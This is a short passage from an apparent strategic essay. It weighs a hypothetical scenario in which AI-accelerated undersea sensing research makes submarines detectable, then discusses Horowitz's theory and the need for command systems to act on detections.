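Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made what used to be a century of progress. That would put it about fifty years ahead of where it was expected to be when the last of America's planned Columbia-class missile submarines retires, and that submarine would not yet have made its first patrol. The scenario is only an illustration. AI has shown promise in the search for materials that might make better sensors, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

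Horowitz's theory allows for such cases, since innovations that require little organizational change tend to favor states that are already rich. But even a navy that could detect every submarine would still need to sort the reports and get an aircraft or ship to the right place in time, as Fighter Command had to in 1940.
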